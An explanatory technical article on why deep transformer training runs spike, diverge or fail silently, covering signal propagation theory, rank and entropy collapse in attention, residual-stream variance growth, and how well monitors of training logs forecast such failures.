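# Signal propagation theory and the predictability of training instabilities in large transformers

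## Deep transformers and the ways their training fails

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions, so that its predictions fit a large body of text. The loss measures how badly the predictions fit. In a healthy run it falls quickly at first, then slowly for weeks or months.

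In some training runs, the loss jumps, or it climbs and never comes back down. A run that fails late wastes most of its computing budget. Signal propagation theory describes how quantities grow or shrink as they pass through a network's layers. It explains much of why deep networks can be hard to train, and it has shaped how engineers build them. A harder and more practical question is whether the theory and its related measurements can predict that a particular large run will fail.

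### What a transformer computes

Each token enters the network as a vector, and every layer adds to it. The running total is the residual stream. For example, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) has about 375 billion parameters, 61 layers and a residual stream of 6,144 numbers per token.

A layer has two sub-layers, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each one computes an update from the stream and adds it back:

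$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

The plain $x_\ell$ on the right is the identity path, which carries a layer's input to later layers unchanged. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats the equation as one time step, with depth as time. Small disturbances can then grow or die out over the layers, as they do over time in a mechanical system.

Attention moves information between tokens. The block multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is the inner product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their length. These scores are the attention logits. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

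$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The block averages the values using those weights, then multiplies the result by one more matrix to get the output for token $i$. Softmax is sensitive to the scale of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but scores of 20, 10 and 0 give the leading token a weight of about 0.99995. The feed-forward block acts on each token separately, applying a nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications.

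Normalization keeps the inputs to these blocks at a standard size. RMSNorm, the common choice today, divides a vector of $d$ numbers by its root mean square:

$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and most models also multiply each $y_j$ by a learned factor. Multiplying the input vector by a thousand leaves the output almost unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean before rescaling.

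After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the output logits, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the training text, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, about 10.8, which is a useful reference point for judging high losses.

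### Training, and why depth matters

To improve the weights, the training program needs the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes it from the last layer to the first. By the chain rule, each layer multiplies the gradient by its Jacobian $J_\ell$, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_0} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_L}\, J_{L-1} J_{L-2} \cdots J_0$$

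Suppose every layer multiplies the size of the gradient by the same factor, its gain. Over 100 layers, a gain of 1.1 multiplies the gradient by $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by about 0.00003. Over ten layers, the same gains give factors of only 2.6 and 0.35, which training can easily tolerate. A small error in the design of a layer that hardly matters in a shallow network can therefore ruin the training of a deep one.

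Real layers are less uniform than this. A layer's Jacobian stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the stack reaches the full product of the layers' largest gains only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. Farid measured this alignment in Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers. The logarithm of the whole stack's gain was 52% of the sum of the logarithms of the layers' largest gains before training and 22% at the end. Training made the individual layers much more sensitive but raised the sensitivity of the stack far less. The product of the layers' largest gains is therefore an upper limit on the stack's gain, and sometimes a very loose one.

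Designers can set the gain near one at initialization, when the starting weights are chosen at random. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew most weights from a truncated normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. They used this scale because a sum of $n$ independent random terms, each with variance $1/n$, has variance one. But the optimizer changes the weights from the first training step, so the gain may not stay near one.

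The simplest optimizer subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate $\eta$. Large language models mostly use Adam, which keeps two moving averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. If a gradient holds steady, the fraction is close to plus or minus one whatever the gradient's size, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ at each step. Gradients that are uniformly a thousand times too large therefore do no harm by themselves under Adam. Sudden changes in gradient size can cause problems because the averages take several steps to adjust, and so can gradients so small that $\epsilon$ is much larger than they are. The variant AdamW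 also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

Warm-up and gradient clipping are two further standard precautions. Warm-up raises the learning rate from near zero to its peak over the first few thousand steps. Gradient clipping caps the length of the whole gradient vector. With a cap of 1, for example, the program divides a gradient of length 5 by 5, which preserves its direction. All six K2-Horizon models used AdamW with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a cap of 1.0 and an initial warm-up of 3,000 or 4,500 steps. These settings have changed little since Wortsman and colleagues used the same betas, the same cap and 5,000 warm-up steps three years earlier. In the largest K2-Horizon model, clipping affected only outlier gradients, on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of training and 0.5% in the second.

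### Fast spikes, slow divergence and silent faults

A fast loss spike is a sharp rise in the loss that usually reverses within a few steps. "Sharp" needs a definition before anyone can count spikes, and the K2 Team compares each loss $y_t$ with its own recent history:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median covers a trailing window of 1% of training. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from that median, and the constant puts it on the scale of a standard deviation. A spike episode begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one mild case, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected.

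Many spikes do no lasting damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a biological foundation model, reports essentially the same loss on held-out data for checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after each prominent spike. Others require intervention. In the training run for K2-Horizon's predecessor, described in *K2-V2* (2025), engineers let a narrow spike pass but responded to a cluster of wide ones with a rollback, resuming from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

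Training diverges when the loss rises and does not recover. This typically happens slowly, as some internal quantity, such as the attention logits or the output logits, grows in magnitude until the network stops working. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced both kinds of growth in small models by raising the learning rate. Divergence can also begin with a jump. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports "irreversible steps" in the loss, after which a run continues but never converges. The jumps did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers and seemed more likely as depth increased. This pattern is consistent with gains compounding across layers, but it does not prove that they caused the jumps.

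In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) count a run as diverged if its loss ever exceeds 50 or its gradient norm exceeds 500. This definition is convenient, but strict enough to miss some failed runs. A language model that had collapsed to guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so it would not count as diverged unless its gradient norm exceeded 500.

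Faults that don't show in the loss for thousands of steps waste the most compute. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained models of 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the usual compute-optimal amount. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher rate rose steadily until the end. Its output logits had been growing throughout, and Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to rounding error, which grows with the logits. Hardware faults can be just as hard to notice. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, describe corrupted calculations that may look like harmless noise or may cause spikes, divergence or stalled progress.

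A silent fault often ends as a divergence, so how engineers classify a failure depends partly on what they were measuring. The distinction still matters in practice because the latest checkpoint is usually sound after a fast spike, whereas after a silent fault it already contains the problem, as perhaps do many earlier checkpoints.

### Three different forecasts

"Predicting instability" can mean three things, and success at one says little about the others.

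Before training, an engineer may want to know whether a configuration can train at all. The evidence comes from the untrained network, which is what signal propagation theory mainly studies. Kim and colleagues, for example, pass data once through a freshly initialized network and compute a risk score from how each layer transforms the residual stream.

Before an expensive run, researchers want to know whether a larger model will stay stable with settings that worked on smaller ones. Wortsman and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest attention logits of several small models and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01 without a particular safeguard. The model diverged when they trained it under those conditions.

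During a run, engineers use the measurements they record to judge whether it is about to fail. These include the loss, the gradient norm, and perhaps measurements from inside the network.

The two runs by Chen and colleagues show why it is useful to distinguish these. The runs differed in learning rate, which does not affect a forward pass through an untrained network. A score computed from that pass alone would have been the same for both runs, yet one of them failed.

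### How to score an alarm

Suppose a monitor gives seven runs a risk score, and three of them later fail. The failing runs scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the healthy ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a failing run with a healthy one, and in nine of them the failing run has the higher score. The monitor's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is that fraction, 9/12, or 0.75. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that assigns scores at random averages 0.5.

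AUROC describes a ranking, but an engineer has to choose a threshold at which to act. An alarm on a healthy run is a false alarm, and a lower threshold catches more failures at the price of more of them:

| Alarm if score is above | Failing runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common failure is, which AUROC does not reflect. If only one run in twenty fails, 12 of 240 runs will fail. At the rates in the middle row, the monitor would catch 8 of them but also flag 57 of the 228 healthy runs, so 57 of its 65 alarms would be false.

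Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure it predicts. If the alarm sounds at step 9,000 and the run fails at step 10,000, the lead time is 1,000 steps. A monitor can be excellent at recognizing failures but nearly useless for predicting them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports this gap for failures in generated text, which is a different problem from failures in training runs. Detectors with an AUROC above 0.999 reached at best about 0.17 on one measure of advance warning.

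Failures in real training runs are hard to predict from ordinary logs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used public logs to compare 100 failed runs with 200 matched healthy ones. Given the logged curve and the run's settings, the best language models reached an AUROC of 0.73 when the failure was 2% of the training budget away, and 0.61 to 0.67 at 10%. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures, except for one alarm that did better but used the same quantity that had defined 38 of the failures. The monitors had no measurements from inside the network, so the result limits what the loss curve and other ordinary logs can reveal but leaves open whether better measurements would help.

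Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.995 for their forecast made before training, but this is not directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' score. Kim and colleagues rank configurations that differ in basic design, including some with no normalization, and part of the high score probably reflects how different those configurations are. Zhao and colleagues matched each failing run with healthy ones, which makes the task harder.

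Whether a per-step false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on the length of the run and on what happens after each alarm. A detector for hardware faults in *TrainSDC* (2026) gave one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps and caught between 41% and 86% of deliberately injected faults, depending on the model and the size of the fault. At that rate, there would be about 280 false alarms over the 450,000 steps of the largest K2-Horizon model. That is tolerable for TrainSDC because an alarm only makes the system repeat one step before it updates the weights. If each alarm meant a rollback, the same rate would make the detector unusable.

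## How signals and gradients change with depth in an untrained network

Before training, every weight in a network is a random number, which makes the network easy to analyse. In a wide layer, each unit sums many independent random terms, so averages over the layer are nearly the same for every random draw. A few equations describe how these averages change from one layer to the next.

### Variance, similarity and the edge of chaos

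Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived these equations for a plain fully connected network, with no attention, identity path or normalization. Layer $\ell$ computes

$$h^\ell = W^\ell \phi(h^{\ell-1}) + b^\ell$$

where $\phi$ is an S-shaped function such as tanh. The weights have mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ for a layer with $N$ inputs, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Let $q^\ell$ be the mean square of the entries of $h^\ell$. When one squares the sum and averages, the cross terms vanish because the weights are independent with mean zero. That leaves

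$$q^\ell = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(\sqrt{q^{\ell-1}}\,z\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

with $z$ a standard normal variable. For tanh, $q$ settles at a fixed point $q^*$, often within four layers.

Now send two different inputs through the same network and let $c^\ell$ be the correlation between their vectors at layer $\ell$. Once both have reached the size $q^*$,

$$c^\ell = \frac{1}{q^*}\left(\sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2)] + \sigma_b^2\right)$$

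where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are Gaussian with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c^{\ell-1}$. Identical inputs stay identical, so $c = 1$ is always a fixed point. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map there:

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right]$$

If $\chi_1$ is below one, differences shrink at every layer and all inputs end up alike, which physicists call the ordered phase. If it is above one, similar inputs drift apart, which is the chaotic phase. The border between them, $\chi_1 = 1$, is the edge of chaos. $\chi_1$ is also the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small disturbance, so the layer's gain is $\sqrt{\chi_1}$.

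Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a limit on depth. Near the fixed point $c^*$, the correlation's distance from $c^*$ shrinks as $e^{-\ell/\xi_c}$, where $\xi_c$ is a number of layers. In the ordered phase $\xi_c = -1/\ln\chi_1$, which becomes infinite at the edge of chaos. In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by $\chi_1$, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

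A worked case is easiest with the error function in place of tanh, because the integrals then have exact solutions: the expectation in the first recursion is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2q}{1+2q}$, and $\chi_1 = \frac{4}{\pi}\sigma_w^2/\sqrt{1+4q^*}$. Take $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$. The fixed point is $q^* \approx 0.288$ and $\chi_1 \approx 0.868$. Two inputs that start with correlation 0.60 have correlations of 0.66, 0.71 and 0.76 after the next three layers, and 0.98 after twenty. Changing only the weight variance gives:

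| $\sigma_w^2$ | $\chi_1$ | $\xi_c$ (layers) | $6\xi_c$ (layers) | Change in gradient length over 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.868 | 7 | 42 | × 0.0008 |
| 1.3 | 0.977 | 43 | 260 | × 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.155 | 10 | 61 | × 1,300 |

The edge of chaos lies at about $\sigma_w^2 = 1.38$.

The column for $6\xi_c$ matters because Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks learned when their depth was below roughly $6\xi_c$. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the boundary did not visibly depend on the dataset, the optimizer or the training time. They had no explanation for the factor of six, but $\xi_c$, which is calculated for an untrained network, correctly predicted which networks would learn.

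*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) disputes this interpretation, objecting that the literature never defines "signal propagation" and that two inputs do not lose their signal just because they become more alike. The second objection is fair, because if a layer halves every difference between inputs, exact arithmetic could still recover them. An experiment by Schoenholz and colleagues bears on whether only vanishing gradients matter and the similarity of inputs is a by-product. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout removes the edge of chaos but still allows gradients of stable size. With only 1% of units switched off, networks deeper than about 100 layers failed to train, and the limit followed $\xi_c$ rather than the depth scale for gradient size. The real reason $\xi_c$ matters may be that it also governs how well the gradients from different inputs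 agree.

### Rank collapse

In a transformer, the vectors to compare are the representations of the tokens in one sequence. Attention averages over these vectors, which makes them more alike. In rank collapse, all tokens end up with nearly the same representation.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that a stack of attention blocks with nothing else collapses extremely fast. Let $r$ measure how far the tokens are from being identical. One block gives

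$$r_{\ell+1} \le k\, r_\ell^3$$

where $k$ depends on the weights. One factor of $r$ comes from the differences that attention averages. The other two come from the scores, which vary between tokens only through a product of two such differences. As the tokens become alike, so do their attention patterns, and the averaging becomes more thorough. With $k = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. Dong and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks can slow the collapse, that layer normalization does not prevent it, and that the identity path can stop it. When they removed the identity path from three well-known models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, all three collapsed within a few layers.

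The identity path turns out to be a weaker protection than this suggests. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, assumed that attention in an untrained network is uniform, so that every token receives the same average vector. Let $q$ now be a token's mean squared entry, $p$ the same average for the product of two different tokens, and $\rho = p/q$ their similarity. In a long sequence, the average vector has mean square $p$. If the value weights preserve length, adding it to the residual stream turns $q$ into $q + p$ and $p$ into $2p$. A little algebra then gives

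$$\frac{\rho_{\ell+1}}{1-\rho_{\ell+1}} = 2\,\frac{\rho_\ell}{1-\rho_\ell}$$

Each attention block doubles the odds $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the similarity between tokens. A similarity of 0.05 therefore rises to 0.98 after ten layers and 0.995 after twelve, even though the identity path is intact. Scaling each block's output by $1/\sqrt{L}$, in a network of $L$ layers, would limit the final similarity to about 0.13.

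Noci and colleagues also showed why collapse hinders learning. If all tokens are the same, changing the attention weights doesn't change the attention output, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the query and key weights. In their approximation, the squared gradient norm is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the similarity between tokens, so at a similarity of 0.98 the gradient norm is 2% of what it would be for unrelated tokens.

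This does not happen in every untrained transformer. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that with 10% dropout and a standard initialization, the similarity settles below one.

### Attention as a random energy model

The assumption of uniform attention fails once the attention scores spread widely enough. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, dropped this assumption and analysed the softmax directly, in the limit of infinitely long sequences. They noticed that one token's attention weights on all $T$ tokens have the same form as the state probabilities in the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida analysed in 1981. That model has about $e^N$ states with random energies, and the probability of a state is an exponential of its energy divided by the sum of these exponentials over all states. In attention, the states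 are tokens and the energies are the scores, which are Gaussian because the query and key weights are random.

Since $T$ plays the part of $e^N$, $N$ corresponds to $\ln T$. Energies in Derrida's model have a variance proportional to $N$, so Giorlandino and Goldt gave the attention scores a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_a = \beta\sqrt{\ln T}$$

for tokens with $q = 1$. The number $\beta$ measures how large the initial query and key weights are, on a scale that makes different sequence lengths comparable.

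The threshold comes from how softmax weights Gaussian scores. For unrelated tokens with $q = 1$ and $p = 0$, about $T e^{-a^2/2\sigma_a^2}$ scores lie near a value $a$, and each adds $e^a$ to the softmax denominator. Their combined contribution is largest at $a = \sigma_a^2$, but the highest of $T$ scores is about $\sigma_a\sqrt{2\ln T}$. If $\sigma_a^2$ is below that maximum, many tokens score near $\sigma_a^2$ and share the weight. If it is above, no token scores that high, and the few highest scores take most of the weight. The threshold is therefore $\sigma_a = \sqrt{2 \ln T}$, or $\beta = \sqrt{2}$.

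When tokens overlap, part of the score is common to the whole row, and the softmax cancels it. The variance that counts is $\sigma_a^2\, q(q-p)$, and the threshold becomes

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}}$$

For $T = 1{,}024$, $q = 1$ and $p = 0$, it corresponds to a score standard deviation of about 3.7. For a sequence of about a million tokens, the standard deviation would be 5.3.

To describe the two sides of the threshold, Giorlandino and Goldt used the sum of the squared attention weights in a row, $Y = \sum_s A_{ts}^2$. It is $1/T$ for uniform attention and 1 if a single token takes all the weight, so $1/Y$ is roughly the number of tokens that matter. For infinitely long sequences,

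$$Y = 0 \ \text{ for } \beta < \beta_c, \qquad Y = 1 - \frac{\beta_c}{\beta} \ \text{ for } \beta > \beta_c$$

and a single attention block without an identity path changes the similarity to

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)\,Y + \rho}$$

$Y = 0$ below the threshold, so $\rho' = 1$ for any positive starting similarity. A single block therefore causes rank collapse, and only the identity path can preserve the differences between tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this effect rank collapse in width because it comes from the length of the context rather than the number of layers.

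Above the threshold, the tokens stay distinct, but attention concentrates on a few of them. At $\beta = 1.8$, $Y$ is 0.21, so about five tokens matter, however long the sequence is. The random weights determine which tokens these are, regardless of their content. This is entropy collapse at initialization, and an identity path cannot fix it. The same collapse can develop later, when training makes the scores grow.

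The threshold is not sharp for real sequences, which are finite. Giorlandino and Goldt expect the formulas to be accurate up to $\beta_c/2$, where the fluctuations of the softmax denominator stop being Gaussian, and the behavior to change gradually between $\beta_c/2$ and $\beta_c$. Their non-rigorous estimate is that the error in $Y$ is of order $T^{-1+\beta^2/\beta_c^2}$. With 1,024 tokens, this is 0.006 at $\beta_c/2$ and 0.27 at $0.9\beta_c$. With a million tokens, it is still 0.07 at $0.9\beta_c$. A cautious designer would therefore keep $\beta$ below $\beta_c/2$.

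Giorlandino and Goldt calculated the expected squared gradient of the query and key weights and found that it vanishes when the tokens are already identical, as Noci and colleagues had shown, and also whenever $\beta < \beta_c$, even if the tokens are all different. Their printed formula contains an error, since it gives a negative value for a squared length when $p = 0$ and $\beta$ is very large. The error does not affect the conclusion for small $\beta$, and in their simulations with 2,048 to 8,192 tokens the gradients did fall towards zero below $\beta_c/2$.

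The settings that avoid entropy collapse seem to leave attention unable to learn. They argue that attention can still learn because the token embeddings receive gradients through the identity path. The first update changes the embeddings and breaks the symmetric geometry the calculation assumes, so the result no longer applies. Adam's rescaling of small gradients probably helps too.

### From equations to a trainability diagram

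To predict whether a deep network can train, Giorlandino and Goldt follow $q$ and $p$ through the layers. They give the attention block's identity path an adjustable strength $\alpha$, where 1 is the usual value. For a Post-LN network, which normalizes after each residual addition, one layer takes four steps:

1. Compute $\beta_c$ from the current $q$ and $p$, and then $Y = \max(0,\, 1-\beta_c/\beta)$.
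2. Apply attention and add the identity path: $q$ becomes $\sigma_v^2\,(p + (q-p)Y) + \alpha^2 q$, and $p$ becomes $(\sigma_v^2 + \alpha^2)\,p$. Here $\sigma_v^2$ sets the size of the value weights.
3. Normalize: divide $p$ by $q$, and set $q$ to 1.
4. Apply the fully connected recursions to the feed-forward block, add its identity path and normalize again.

Repeating this for every layer and every pair of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ gives a map with three regions. The map shows entropy collapse where $\beta$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, the threshold in the first layer, and rank collapse where $\beta$ is small but the similarity reaches one before the last layer. The remaining region, with small $\beta$ and a strong identity path, should be trainable.

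Below the threshold, steps 2 and 3 again reduce to the odds rule, with a factor of $1 + \sigma_v^2/\alpha^2$ instead of 2. Giorlandino and Goldt tested the map with $\sigma_v^2 = 0.2$ in a 60-layer version of BERT, a model in which every token can attend to every other. At $\alpha = 1$ the factor is 1.2 per layer, which compounds to about 56,000 over the 60 layers. At $\alpha = 2$ it is 1.05, which compounds to about 19. The feed-forward blocks change these figures somewhat.

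They trained the models to fill in masked words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With the usual software defaults, which gave $\beta \approx 0.02$, the 60-layer models learned at $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2$ but failed at $\alpha = 1$, as the map predicted. Models with $\beta = 1.8$ failed at all three values of $\alpha$. These models had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause. The measured similarities in untrained networks closely followed the predicted curves.

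This is good evidence for the three regions but much weaker evidence for where the borders lie. The two values of $\beta$ differ by a factor of 90, so the predicted threshold could move a long way between them without changing any result. The border also depends on more than the initial weights, since cutting the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 partly relieved the entropy collapse in a separate test with a single-layer model.

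Better evidence that averaging over the sequence drives rank collapse comes from subtracting the average, which should prevent the collapse if this explanation is right. Giorlandino and Goldt did this in a 30-layer model, and it trained in a setting where the ordinary version failed.

### Where the assumptions give out

The $\sqrt{\ln T}$ law depends on particular assumptions about the scores, and other assumptions give other laws. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found a critical scale of $\ln T$ in a simplified model, where tokens collapse to a single direction on one side of that scale and do not interact on the other. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives $T^{2/(d-1)}$ for tokens scattered at random around a query in $d$ dimensions. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling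 of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain much of the disagreement. The critical scale depends on how many scores lie close to the highest one, and that number varies with the assumptions about the tokens. If a context grows from 1,024 tokens to about a million, the critical scale rises by a factor of 1.4 under $\sqrt{\ln T}$, 2 under $\ln T$ and 4 under $(\ln T)^2$, which also appears in this literature. Training changes the distribution of scores, so a law that is exact for random weights may not hold for long once training starts.

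Most large language models are also causal, unlike BERT, meaning each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first tokens average over very few others, so two numbers no longer describe the geometry. In a 50-layer causal model with sequences of about 200 tokens, Giorlandino and Goldt found that their theory failed for the first 50 tokens and worked well for the last 50.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) treated the causal case in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, replacing random attention with an even average over all preceding tokens. For long sequences, their formula reduces to the same odds rule, with a factor of $1 + 1/9$ per attention block at their initial weights. The feed-forward blocks lower the similarity by at most about 0.01 per layer. Their measurements in untrained 48-layer models matched the predicted growth, and subtracting the average suppressed it.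 Rank collapse therefore does not depend on BERT's form of attention. It is slower in Pre-LN networks, which normalize only the input of each block, because the residual stream grows with depth and each block's output becomes a smaller share of it.

The theory's most serious limitation is that it assumes random weights. With default settings, $\beta$ starts at about a seventieth of the threshold, and the theory does not predict whether training will increase the scores enough to reach it.

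Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, showed that networks can collapse even after a healthy start. They trained small Pre-LN language models of 9 to 11 million parameters for 1,500 steps, then gradually weakened the identity path to 2% of its normal strength. The token representations collapsed onto one direction, and the loss rose to about 7.6, almost exactly that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Wang and colleagues derive the same floor for any fully collapsed network. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the query and key gradients were below 0.000001 in every layer, against 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. Noci and colleagues had derived this effect for random weights, and here it appeared in trained networks.

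Restoring the identity path brought back the differences between tokens, but only once its strength was at least 12 times the value at which the collapse had begun. Every network was still healthy when Hofmann and Mäder lowered the strength to 0.1, but when they reset collapsed networks to that value, only two of eight recovered. The outcome at a given strength therefore depended on the network's history, whereas a trainability diagram assigns a single outcome to each setting.

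Hofmann and Mäder also tested a more realistic cause of token collapse than a weakened identity path. They took eight healthy 24-layer networks, left the identity path unchanged, and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The token representations collapsed within ten updates. In all eight networks they later became varied again without intervention, but the final losses were 0.86 to 1.04 higher than those of identical copies trained without the increase. When the learning rate was multiplied by 32 instead, none of the networks recovered in the time allowed.

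The theory's central quantity, the size of the query and key gradients, was also a poor predictor of recovery after these bursts. Hofmann and Mäder had registered a prediction that it would show which networks recovered soonest, but after the milder burst its rank correlation with recovery was −0.10. The excess loss at the moment of collapse was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.79.

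## Residual connections and the identity path through the layers

Hofmann and Mäder's networks collapsed when they weakened the identity path. The same path also keeps signals and gradients at a workable size. To see how, start from the vector $x_\ell$ entering some sub-layer and substitute the residual equation into itself until sub-layer $L$:

$$x_L = x_\ell + \sum_{i=\ell}^{L-1} f_i(x_i)$$

The earlier vector appears in the later one with a coefficient of exactly 1, however many sub-layers lie between them. Differentiating gives the backward pass:

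$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_\ell} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_L}\left(I + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_\ell}\sum_{i=\ell}^{L-1} f_i(x_i)\right)$$

The identity matrix $I$ lets the gradient at the top of the network reach every earlier sub-layer without passing through any weights. The terms added to $I$ can still make the gradient too large, but they can make it vanish only by cancelling $I$ almost exactly. Kaiming He and colleagues pointed this out in 2016 for image-recognition networks.

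The coefficient has to be very close to 1, because a factor slightly above or below 1 at every sub-layer compounds over depth like any other gain.

### The size of the stream after sixty additions

Even with a perfect identity path, the updates accumulate. If an update is uncorrelated with the stream, their variances add, and the total depends on how large each update is. A 30-layer transformer has 60 sub-layers, so for a stream that starts with variance 1:

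| Update added by each sub-layer | Variance after 60 sub-layers |
|---|---|
| As large as the stream itself | $2^{60} \approx 10^{18}$ |
| Variance 1 at every depth | 61 |
| As large as the stream, times $1/\sqrt{60}$ | 2.7 |

Doubling happens in a network without normalization whose sub-layers preserve the variance of their input. In a Pre-LN network, each sub-layer receives a normalized vector, so its update has about the same size at every depth and the variance grows only linearly. Scaling the updates by $1/\sqrt{L}$ multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/L$ per sub-layer, and $(1+1/L)^L$ stays below 2.72 at any depth. (CompleteP, a rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones, divides by $L$ instead.)

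Linear growth causes no numerical problems, but it weakens the late layers. The sixtieth update supplies only 1/61 of the final variance. *Transformers Get Stable* offers this as an explanation for why removing almost half of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers, from the deep end, barely affected its question answering.

The table assumes a convenient size for the updates. *Transformers Get Stable* derives the actual size by finding a variance formula for each component and chaining the formulas from the embeddings to the output and back. For example, suppose the input to a feed-forward block has $d$ entries with variance $\sigma^2$, the block has $4d$ hidden units, and its two weight matrices have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$.

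1. Each hidden unit sums $d$ terms, so its variance is $d\sigma_1^2\sigma^2$.
2. The nonlinear function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, which halves the mean square.
3. Each output sums $4d$ hidden units, which gives $4d\sigma_2^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} d\sigma_1^2\sigma^2 = 2d^2\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2\sigma^2$.
4. Dropout at rate $p$ divides this by $1-p$.

A designer who wants an output variance of 1 can solve for the weights: $\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_2^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sqrt{(1-p)/2}$.

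For the attention block, the corresponding formula is $d^2\sigma_v^2\sigma_o^2\sigma^2 r/(1-p)$, where $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$ are the variances of the value and output weights and $r$ is the correlation between tokens. The factor $r$ appears because averaging over many tokens cancels whatever they don't share. The size of the attention update therefore depends on how similar the tokens are, which changes with depth, so the calculation has to track both variance and correlation. The starting correlation comes from repeated words in the text and is estimated using Zipf's law of word frequencies.

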